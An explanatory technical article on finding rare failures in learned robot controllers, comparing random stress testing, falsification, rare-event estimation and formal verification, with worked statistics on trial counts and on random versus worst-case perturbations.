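# Finding rare failures in robot control: sampling-based stress testing compared with formal verification

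## What is a rare failure of a robot controller, and how is one looked for?

A robot controller is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In many recent robots, it is a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation, and its developers cannot tell from the network's weights where it will fail. They have two broad ways to find out before the robot goes into use. In stress testing, they run the robot and controller in a simulator many times under varied conditions and watch for failures. In formal verification, they model the robot and controller mathematically and try to prove that the model does not fail in any of a set of cases they state beforehand.

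Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers often validate a system late in its development, when it already works well and the remaining failures can be extremely rare. The robot and its surroundings act on each other step after step, so a failure is usually a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences is enormous.

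### A walking robot

Suppose a four-legged robot with 12 joints, three per leg, has to walk forward over flat ground while something keeps pushing it. Most of the numbers in this example come from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a very similar set-up with the quadruped robot ANYmal.

The controller, which machine-learning papers call the policy, is a small neural network with two hidden layers. At each control step, which lasts 0.02 seconds, it receives 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, the angle and speed of each joint, and the 12 joint targets from the previous step. It returns 12 new joint targets, and a simple feedback loop drives the motors toward them. The commanded speed is 0.4 metres per second. A horizontal force also acts on the body at every step. Its forward-backward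 and sideways components each lie between −100 and 100 newtons, and in the simplest kind of test a random number generator picks new values for both at each step. The run stops after 500 steps (ten seconds), or earlier if the robot falls. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same limit for another small walking robot.

A robot and its controller form a closed loop, so the controller's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a push at step 40 tilts the body, which changes the observation at step 41. The controller responds with different joint targets, which change where the legs are when the next push arrives at step 42. A developer who checks the network on one observation at a time, as one might check an image classifier, learns little about these effects.

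A rollout is one run of the closed loop from a starting state to the end of the task. A disturbance is anything that affects the rollout but that the controller does not choose. Here, the disturbances are the pushes. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* also lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather. Shi and colleagues add errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation and hazardous commands from its user.

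Two force components over 500 steps make 1,000 numbers. The starting state adds another 36, with twelve for the position, orientation and motion of the body and the rest for the angle and speed of each joint. If nothing else in the simulator is random, these 1,036 numbers determine the entire rollout, so each possible rollout corresponds to a point in a 1,036-dimensional space.

### What counts as failure, and by how much

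A specification is a precise statement of what counts as success or failure in a rollout. Shi and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the robot falls over or its body hits something. They keep this specification separate from the reward used to train the controller, because such rewards mostly measure how well the robot follows its commanded speed, and a robot can follow a command badly without falling.

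For the example a single quantity will do. Suppose the body normally rides 50 centimetres above the ground, and the specification requires it to stay above 25 centimetres at every step. (Both figures are invented.) The margin is a number for how far a rollout stayed from failure:

$$m(s_0, x) = \min_{t = 1, \dots, 500} \left( h_t - 25 \text{ cm} \right)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{500})$ is the sequence of pushes and $h_t$ is the height of the body at step $t$. A rollout in which the body dips to 40 centimetres has a margin of 15. One in which it dips to 27 has a margin of 2, and although the robot walked on in both, the second came much closer to a fall. At zero or below, the rollout has failed.

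Specifications with several clauses need more care, and engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A program can turn such a formula into a margin mechanically. "At all times" becomes a minimum over time, and "at least one of these" becomes a maximum over the alternatives, so with horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$ the margin is

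$$\min_t \max \left( d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100 \right).$$

The literature usually calls this quantity robustness, while *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it the satisfaction margin. When a formula mixes units, such as degrees of tilt and metres of height, the variable with the larger numbers can dominate the result. Rescaling the variables to correct this requires knowing their ranges in advance.

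Corso and colleagues also separate safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually does. A single recorded rollout can refute a safety property, but not a liveness property such as "the robot eventually reaches the door", because the robot might still get there after the recording ends. Adding a deadline solves this, since a 100-second rollout can show that the robot did not reach the door within 100 seconds.

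### Rare under which conditions?

The failure region $F$ is the set of starting states and disturbance sequences that lead to a violation of the specification. In the example, it is the set of points in the 1,036-dimensional space where the margin is zero or negative. The robot, the controller and the specification determine $F$, so defining it requires no probabilities.

It comes in with a distribution $p$ over starting states and disturbance sequences, which describes how often each occurs. The failure probability is the chance that a rollout drawn from $p$ ends in failure. Corso and colleagues write it as the expected value of an indicator, a function equal to 1 when the rollout fails and 0 when it does not. With the starting state included, this becomes

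$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0, x) \sim p} \left[ \mathbb{1}\{ m(s_0, x) \le 0 \} \right] = \int_F p(s_0, x) \, ds_0 \, dx.$$

The integral adds up the probability that $p$ places on the failure region. A failure is therefore rare only relative to a particular $p$, and changing $p$ can make the same failure common even if the controller is unchanged.

Suppose the walking robot falls only if the leftward push on it stays above 80 newtons for 15 steps in a row, about a third of a second. The random number generator draws each push independently and evenly between −100 and 100 newtons, so one push in ten is strong enough, and the chance of 15 in a row is $10^{-15}$. Such a streak could begin at any of 486 steps in a rollout, but the failure probability is still below one in a trillion. In a crowded corridor, however, where people lean on the robot, a steady shove of a third of a second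 is an ordinary event.

Real sensor errors also depend on conditions. Shi and colleagues compared the ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They note that such errors tend to grow considerably on uneven or slippery ground outdoors, and when something pushes the robot. A tester who fits the noise distribution to indoor recordings will therefore treat some errors as rare even though they are common on a wet slope. Engineers can build $p$ from expert judgement or recorded data, but in both cases any errors in $p$ carry over to the failure probability.

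### Three questions

People who ask whether a controller is safe may be asking whether the failure region contains any points, whether someone can find one, or how likely the controller is to fail in use.

Answering one of these three questions only sometimes answers the others. A single failing rollout proves that failures exist but gives almost no information about how often they occur, and a thousand rollouts without a failure don't prove that the failure region is empty. A proof that the region is empty answers all three questions for the conditions it covers, because no failure can be found there and the failure probability is zero under every distribution that stays within those conditions. A tiny failure probability is a much weaker result. Even if random pushes have only a one-in-a-billion chance of making the robot fall, an opponent who chooses the pushes might be able to make it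 fall every time.

Random testing draws starting states and disturbances from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. It most directly addresses the third question, because the fraction of failed rollouts estimates the failure probability under that distribution. It can also find a failure, but only by chance.

Falsification is the search for one rollout that violates the specification, so it addresses the second question. The search may use earlier rollouts to decide what to try next, and it does not have to follow $p$. A common refinement is to look for the most likely failure, the failing point where $p(s_0, x)$ is highest; adaptive stress testing is the best-known method of this kind. The likelihood of that one failure does not answer the third question, because the failure probability sums over the whole failure region, where many less likely failures may together outweigh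 the likeliest one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticizes falsification methods for tending to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the region unexplored.

Rare-event estimation addresses the third question when failures are too infrequent to estimate by simple counting. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that mapping the distribution of failures also finds individual failures and makes it possible to identify the most likely one. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the first question, because an estimate near zero doesn't prove that there are no failures.

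Formal verification tries to answer the first question by proving that a mathematical model of the system meets the specification for every case in a stated set. This set replaces the distribution used elsewhere, and choosing it takes as much judgement. Shi and colleagues remark that a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot would be unrealistic. If the set included pushes that strong, the answer would be that failures exist, which would teach nobody anything. If it included only pushes up to 20 newtons, a proof might be easy but cover too little of what the robot will meet.

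### Methods that only run the system

Corso and colleagues sort methods first by the information they use. A black-box method feeds disturbances to the system and observes the output. A white-box method uses a description of the system's internals, such as the equations of motion and the weights of the network, and grey-box methods lie in between. The label depends on what the method uses, so a developer who has every weight may still treat the network as a black box because it is too large to reason about. Their survey covers only black-box methods, which they divide into four families.

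| Family | How it produces disturbances | What it needs from the simulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | Treats the whole disturbance sequence as one point and looks for a lower margin | Only the margin of each finished rollout | The search space grows exponentially with the length of the rollout |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of partial rollouts from the starting state toward failure | The current state, and usually exact replay or a restart from a chosen state | Handles randomness poorly; long tasks can need very large trees |
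| Reinforcement learning | Trains a second policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state | A reset and single steps forward, and usually the current state | Can need many rollouts and delicate training |
| Importance sampling | Draws from a distribution under which failures are more common, then corrects for the change by weighting | A probability model of the disturbances | Needs many failing examples; a poorly chosen distribution makes the estimate unreliable |

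The first three families suit falsification and the search for the most likely failure. Importance sampling is for estimating the failure probability.

None of these methods has a natural stopping point, since there are infinitely many possible tests. Corso and colleagues describe three kinds of stopping rule. Testers can stop when they are confident that the failure probability is below a chosen threshold. They can measure how well their samples fill the space of disturbance sequences, for instance by the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no sample. Or they can measure how well the rollouts fill the space of states, which is more practical for long tasks. However, much of the state space may be unreachable under any disturbance, so this coverage can stay low however long testing continues. A growth measure avoids this problem by letting testers stop once new rollouts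 add little coverage.

### Methods that prove something about a model

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both sampling-based failure analysis and formal methods. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) sorts formal methods for learned robot controllers mainly by the specifications they can handle. Some methods replace the continuous world with a finite set of discrete states and check those exhaustively. Others compute which states the robot can reach (reachability analysis). A third group searches for a certificate function, a formula over the state whose existence implies that the robot stays within a safe set or settles toward a target. The paper places run-time monitoring outside this scheme because a monitor checks for errors during operation rather than verifying the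 controller beforehand.

The reachable set is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states and disturbances. For a neural network controller, this set is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and usually other states too. Suppose that at step 200 the pushes could bring the walking robot's body to any height between 38 and 52 centimetres. The verifier cannot compute that range exactly, but it can calculate that the height must lie between 30 and 55 centimetres. That whole range is above the 25-centimetre limit, so step 200 is safe.

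A method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe model as safe. Over-approximation preserves soundness because it errs only on the side of caution. Stress testing is not sound, because a tester who declares the robot safe after a million rollouts without a failure may be wrong even about the simulated model. Soundness concerns only the model, however, and Wan and colleagues stress that a formal guarantee holds only where the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about the dynamics accurately represent the real task.

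A method is complete if it always produces either a proof or a real counterexample. Corso and colleagues' description of formal verification, as able to find failures where they exist and to prove their absence where they do not, applies to methods that are both sound and complete. A method that relies on over-approximation alone is not complete. If the verifier had calculated a looser range for step 200, say 20 to 60 centimetres, the range would have included heights below the limit that no actual rollout reaches. The method could then give neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the engineer would not know whether the fault lay with the controller or with the approximation.

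## How many random tests does a rare failure take?

Developers usually try random testing first, and the number of rollouts it needs is easy to work out. Each rollout either fails or doesn't, so if the rollouts are independent, running them is like tossing a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability $P_{\text{fail}}$.

### When every rollout succeeds

One rollout succeeds with probability $1 - P_{\text{fail}}$, so the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent rollouts is

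$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n \text{ rollouts}) = (1 - P_{\text{fail}})^n.$$

A robot that falls in one rollout out of a hundred has a 60% chance of getting through 50 rollouts without a fall. Fifty clean rollouts are therefore weak evidence that a robot falls less than 1% of the time.

To turn a clean record into a bound, the tester asks how large $P_{\text{fail}}$ could be before the record became implausible. The usual convention puts the line at a 5% chance. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound

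$$P_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1 - P)$ is close to $-P$ when $P$ is small. After 50 trials on a real robot without a failure, the bound is 5.8%. If the true failure probability were higher than that, the chance of seeing 50 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

By the same equation, the developer would need about 3 million rollouts with no failures to show that the robot fails at most once in a million. At a minute each, a single real robot would have to run nonstop for 5.7 years.

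The robot would also have to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot with a failure probability of one in two million fails at half the allowed rate of one in a million, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million rollouts without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability must be about one in 28 million.

A test with one failure still gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but a looser one. With 50 trials, one failure raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. The general method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of failure probabilities compatible with $k$ failures in $n$ trials. Published bounds differ slightly depending on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials because it uses a two-sided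 interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The one-sided bound used here would be 86.1%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, keeps its rollouts independent by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each one and resetting the simulator in between. This is harder on a real robot, and *Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can all correlate the trials. In an extreme case, a team runs its 50 trials in five sessions of ten, and the lighting in each session decides the outcome of all ten. The team then has only five independent trials, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is still 45%.

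### Estimating the failure probability

Often the tester wants an estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ and not just a ceiling on it. The natural estimate is the fraction of rollouts that failed. The outcome of one rollout, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance $P_{\text{fail}}(1 - P_{\text{fail}})$, and averaging $n$ independent outcomes divides this by $n$. Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing that by $P_{\text{fail}}$ gives the relative error:

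$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{P_{\text{fail}}} \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{fail}}(1 - P_{\text{fail}})}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

The product $n P_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of failures the tester can expect to see. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about $100 / P_{\text{fail}}$ rollouts. Halving the error to 5% requires four times as many rollouts.

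For a failure probability of one in a million, that means 100 million rollouts. If each lasts a minute and 1,000 simulators run in parallel at real-time speed, the job takes about 69 days. The table shows the same calculation for other failure probabilities.

| Failure probability | Chance that 50 rollouts include a failure | Clean rollouts needed for a 95% bound at this level | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error | Time for that estimate on 1,000 simulators |
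|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | about 30 | about 1,000 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | about 300 | about 10,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 | about 100,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | about 3 million | about 100 million | 69 days |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000005% | about 3 billion | about 100 billion | 190 years |

Faster simulators reduce testing time only in proportion to their speed. A simulator that runs at ten times real-time speed cuts 69 days of testing to about a week, but a controller that fails a tenth as often would again take 69 days. For the walking robot that falls only after 15 strong leftward pushes in a row, a trillion rollouts would more likely than not include no falls. At ten seconds each, those rollouts would take 1,000 real-time simulators about 317 years.

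The number of dimensions does not appear anywhere in the error formula. The walking robot's rollouts are points in a 1,036-dimensional space, and a tester who tried to cover that space with a grid, using only ten values per coordinate, would need $10^{1036}$ rollouts. Random sampling avoids this because it never tries to cover the space. It only counts how often the coin comes up "failure", and a coin with a 1% chance of failure behaves the same way whether two numbers or a thousand decided the toss. For estimation by counting, rarity alone sets the number of rollouts. (Dimensions do matter to someone searching for the failures, which is a different task.)

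### What robot evaluations look like in practice

Most published evaluations of robot controllers use far fewer trials than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on controllers for multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 reported experiments on a real robot, but 19 of the 89 did not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15. With 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 26%, and fifteen show that it is below 18%.

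Simulated evaluations can be just as short. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot controllers, uses 10 rollouts per task. At a success rate near 90%, the estimate for any one task is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, so the benchmark reports combined results for all tasks. It recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for drawing conclusions about single tasks.

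In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a team at Toyota Research Institute (TRI LBM Team, 2025) ran 1,800 real-world trials to test whether first training a controller on many tasks makes it better at each one. The team ran 50 rollouts of every combination of task, controller and condition on the real robot, and 200 of nearly every combination in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which controller they were testing, and they ran the controllers in random order from matched starting scenes. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between controllers are easiest to detect.

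Comparing controllers takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per controller, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Abuelsamen says that 20 trials per condition are too few to statistically distinguish two methods that differ by 20 percentage points.

Finding the failures is much easier, because manipulation controllers still fail often. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) compared four methods with 30 real rollouts per task. The best method succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts at assembling a gear and 20 of 30 at removing the lid of a Petri dish. The 95% confidence intervals for its failure rate are 7% to 34% on the gear and 19% to 51% on the lid. Thirty rollouts were too few to measure the rates precisely,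 but they gave the researchers five failures on the gear and ten on the lid to examine.

Random testing works well for common failures. If a controller fails in 5% of rollouts, 50 rollouts have a 92% chance of including at least one failure, and a few hundred will usually produce enough failures to sort by cause. The TRI team found a common failure in simulation without needing a guided search. A controller meant to turn a cup upside down succeeded in only about a third of its rollouts, and in 89 of 200 the robot never moved away from its starting pose. A developer whose controller fails this often would do better to fix the common failures before looking for one-in-a-million failures.

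Simulation can provide more trials, but its success rate may differ from the real robot's. Abuelsamen cites an evaluation in which the same controller succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. More simulated trials would have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval for real performance.

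### Driving to safety

Self-driving cars forced researchers to confront these costs earlier, because the failures that matter most in driving are extremely rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked whether developers could demonstrate the safety of autonomous vehicles by test-driving them. They treated each mile as a trial. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and the zero-failure formula then gives

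$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single fatality, just to show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, since it assumes no fatalities. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a human-level fatality rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require 96 fatalities. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. The requirement is close to the 100-failure rule above because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, or 20% when the standard error is 10%.

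Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is even harder. If their true fatality rate were 20% lower than the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. The required distance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a large one.

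For common events, the same formulas give a feasible test distance. Police-reported crashes happened 190 times per 100 million miles. To show that the 100 cars crash no more often than that, they would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

The mileages still hold, since they follow from the human accident rate and the statistics, but the years depend on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100 cars was larger than any known in 2016. With 10,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take about six weeks and the 8.8 billion about four years. However, all of those miles have to test the same system. If a developer changes the controller after a failure, the earlier miles no longer measure the new version directly, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance would take many millions of miles. They concluded that developers would need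 methods besides test-driving, including simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity is also a problem for developers who train a neural network to recognise or produce dangerous situations instead of relying on random tests. Safety-critical events are so infrequent that most of the available data contain very little information about them, which Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". The network has to learn from a few relevant examples among an enormous number of ordinary ones.

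Liu and Feng's argument is about the gradient, the direction in which a training program adjusts a network's weights. At each step, the program calculates a result $Y$ from each example in a batch, which is how a small change in a weight would affect the training objective, and then averages these results. The true average of $Y$ is $\mu$, and the share of safety-critical examples is $\rho$. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, since in most ordinary driving there is nothing to learn about crashes. The program could then replace every ordinary example's contribution with zero and still get $\mu$ on average.

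The noise would be very different, though. Let $\mathbb{1}_B$ equal 1 for a critical example and 0 for an ordinary one. If $Y^2$ is as large on average for critical examples as for ordinary ones, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mathbb{1}_B) = \rho\, \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho \left( \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \right) = \rho \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

Keeping the ordinary examples therefore makes the variance at least $1/\rho$ times larger, which is a factor of a million if one example in a million is critical. The contributions of the ordinary examples cancel on average but not exactly in any finite batch, and the remainder can obscure the signal from the critical examples.

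The factor of $1/\rho$ is an idealisation. Liu and Feng say that the assumption about $Y^2$ holds approximately at the start of training, when the weights are still random, and that the argument does not strictly need it. If critical examples produce larger gradients than ordinary ones, the penalty is smaller. Discarding the ordinary examples also requires identifying them. In a preprint of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that keeping only the crashes would not be enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be ordinary driving, before another car does something dangerous.

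The problem gets worse as controllers improve, because a safer controller produces fewer critical events to learn from. It also affects robots other than cars. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict when a simulated two-legged walker would fall as it crossed stumps and pits (*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*). Their training data had about 15,600 ordinary samples for every sample that ended in a fall. A network that always predicted "no fall" would have been right more than 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy could not show whether a network had learned to predict falls.

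Bai and colleagues dealt with the imbalance in stages. They filtered out samples that were obviously safe, trained a classifier on the harder ones, and then adjusted it using only the rollouts that ended in a fall. The finished network correctly identified 93% of the falls and 92% of the ordinary samples. Because there are 15,600 ordinary samples per fall, wrongly flagging 8% of them produces about 1,400 false alarms for every fall the network catches.

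## Why do many dimensions and long tasks hide failures from random perturbation?

The number of rollouts a random test needs depends only on how rare the failure is. The number of disturbances and the length of the task help explain why random noise may rarely trigger a failure even when a very small disturbance is enough to cause it.

### A small disturbance in the wrong direction

Suppose we replace the pushes on the walking robot's body with a small torque error at each of its 12 joints at every step, as if its motors were slightly inaccurate. Over 500 steps, the disturbance $x$ consists of $n = 12 \times 500 = 6{,}000$ numbers. The simulator draws each one independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre. The starting state stays fixed.

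Without stray torques, the body never dips below 40 centimetres, so the margin is 15 centimetres. Small torques change the margin roughly in proportion to their size, and the total loss of margin is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{loss of margin} \approx 3 \text{ cm} \times (g_1 x_1 + g_2 x_2 + \dots + g_n x_n) = 3 \text{ cm} \times g \cdot x.$$

The weight $g_i$ measures how strongly the $i$-th torque affects the lowest point of the rollout. With a factor of 3 centimetres (an invented figure) taken out, the vector $g$ has length 1. The robot fails when $g \cdot x$ reaches 5.

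The length of $x$, the square root of the sum of its squares, measures the total size of the disturbance. How much margin a disturbance of length $r$ costs depends on its direction. The worst one points exactly along $g$, with every torque in proportion to its weight, and gives $g \cdot x = r$. For a random direction, imagine turning the coordinate axes until the first one points along $g$. Then $g \cdot x$ is simply the first of 6,000 coordinates. The squares of all the coordinates add up to $r^2$, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square is $r^2/n$ on average. The typical size of $g \cdot x$ is therefore

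$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{6{,}000}} \approx \frac{r}{77}.$$

A random disturbance is therefore about 77 times weaker than the worst one of the same length. Most of its torques cancel out, because each is about as likely to raise the body as to lower it.

In the simulator's noise, each of the 6,000 torques is about 1 newton-metre in size, so $x$ has a length of about 77 and typically changes the margin by 3 centimetres. More exactly, $g \cdot x$ is itself a Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that such a number falls below $z$, the failure probability is

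$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \Phi(5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 2.9 in 10 million. A tester would need about 3.5 million rollouts, on average, to see the first fall.

Gaussian noise makes shorter disturbances more likely, so the most likely failure is the one closest to zero, which has a length of only 5. If all the weights were equal in size, each torque would be about 0.065 newton-metres, a fifteenth of the standard deviation. A robot that keeps walking through millions of rollouts with random torques of around 1 newton-metre would fall under torques a fifteenth as large if every one had the wrong sign.

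Random disturbances here are often large enough to make the robot fall, but they rarely point in the right direction. A disturbance of length 10, twice the minimum needed, makes the robot fall only if it points within 60 degrees of $g$. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions are that close to $g$, but in 6,000 dimensions the share is less than one in $10^{370}$.

The failure probability would be the same with 60 torques or 60,000, because $g \cdot x$ would still have a standard deviation of 1. But the gap between the size of the test noise and the size of a disturbance sufficient to cause failure grows with the number of torques. Ordinary noise has a length of about 8 with 60 torques and about 245 with 60,000, while the most likely failure has a length of 5 in both cases. A test in many dimensions can therefore look much harsher than it is.

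### Turning up the noise

Making the noise larger produces more failures, but it draws the disturbances from a different distribution. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 newton-metres puts failure only 2.5 standard deviations away, and the robot falls in about one rollout in 160. However, the length of the disturbance rises to around 155, whereas almost every disturbance under the original noise has a length between 75 and 80. The original noise would therefore practically never produce any of the rollouts in the new test.

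To convert the new failure rate back into the old one, the tester would have to assume that the weighted sum still holds at a length of 155. This is doubtful for a walking robot, because large torques can make its feet slip or drive its joints to their limits, and it may then fall for reasons unrelated to the original failure. The falls are also hard to learn from, because in a typical one, about 0.1% of the disturbance's squared length lies along $g$ and the rest is irrelevant noise.

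Robot researchers often vary the size of a disturbance much more finely than its direction. *ADP* (2026), which trains a walking controller for a humanoid robot, tests it with pushes from four directions. The test increases the change in speed caused by each push in steps of 0.5 metres per second, and records the largest push at which the success rate, averaged over the four directions, stays above 80%. An average of 80% could mean that the robot survives every push from three directions but only one in five from the fourth.

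For a single horizontal push, testing four directions at right angles is reasonable. No push is more than 45 degrees from a tested one, so under the weighted-sum approximation some tested push has at least about 71% of the effect of the worst push. But a sequence of ten pushes, each from one of four directions, has more than a million possible combinations.

### Random against worst-case noise

The $\sqrt{n}$ gap first drew attention in image recognition. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between two classes is flat or curves only slightly, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer than the worst-case change to alter the label of an image with $d$ numbers. They also showed that if the search for the worst change is limited to combinations of $m$ randomly chosen patterns, the change has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$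 times longer than the true worst case.

Fawzi and his co-authors checked this formula on four networks and found that measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction, even when $m$ was a hundredth of $d$. In the robot example, a tester who searched for the worst combination of 60 random torque patterns would find a failure at a length of about 50, which is ten times the minimum but shorter than ordinary noise. A search can therefore find a failure while controlling only a small part of the disturbance.

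The same geometry also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in random noise to predict how close the nearest error is. For a flat boundary, if noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors with probability $\mu$, the distance is

$$-\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. In their example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. For an image with 3,072 numbers, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times as much. Most of the images they tested on real networks lay close to the predicted relationship.

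The boundary of a robot's failure region may not be flat, since feet make and break contact with the ground, but Ford and colleagues also use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for an error region of any shape. Applied to rollouts, it implies that if at least one in a million fails under Gaussian noise, then at least half of all rollouts lie within 4.75 standard deviations of a failure. With 6,000 torques, this distance is only 6% of the length of the noise already in those rollouts. For a given failure rate, failures are farthest away when the boundary is flat, so assuming a flat boundary doesn't exaggerate how close they are.

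Whether this closeness matters depends on where the disturbances come from. If the stray torques are independent and Gaussian, the failure probability is 2.9 in 10 million, even though a carefully arranged set of tiny torques would also make the robot fall. The closeness matters if something could produce that arrangement, such as an opponent or a badly calibrated motor that always pulls slightly to one side.

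### Measurements on robot controllers

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared random perturbations with deliberately chosen ones on simulated humanoid robots. Both kinds altered the controller's observations, its outputs and the strength of the motors, within the same limits. A second neural network, trained to make the robot fall, chose the deliberate perturbations.

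| How the controller trained | Success under random perturbation | Success under learned perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Without perturbation | 77.3% | 0% |
| With random perturbation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against a learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Training with random perturbations made the controller much better at handling random perturbations but no better at surviving learned ones. Random tests alone would have shown a success rate of 94.4%, without revealing that the controller had not improved against learned perturbations.

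Besides choosing a direction, the learned attacker could observe the robot at each step and adapt, using simulator information that the controller didn't have. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the $\sqrt{n}$ effect. The 95.7% in the last row is for the type of attack the controller trained against, so a different attacker might do better.

Random testing hits harmful directions more often when there are few dimensions. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) scaled the joint torques of simulated legged robots up or down by amounts that stayed constant throughout each rollout. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with three motors, a disturbance is therefore three numbers, each between −30% and +30%. A controller trained with the algorithm TD3 earned an average reward of 3,439 without disturbances,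 2,706 with random ones and 487 with the worst ones a search found.

The random disturbances also raised the standard deviation of the reward from 2 to 1,130, so some rollouts must have gone very badly. A tester who looked at individual rollouts, not just the average, would have noticed a problem quickly.

The gap also depends on the controller. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with six motors, Ayabe and colleagues found that a controller trained with another algorithm, PPO, scored 6,822 without disturbances, 6,579 with random ones and 5,985 with the worst they found. A controller trained only on recorded data, with a method called BCQ, scored 11,414, 8,036 and 244 respectively. Someone choosing between the two on the random test alone would have picked the BCQ controller, which did far worse in the worst case.

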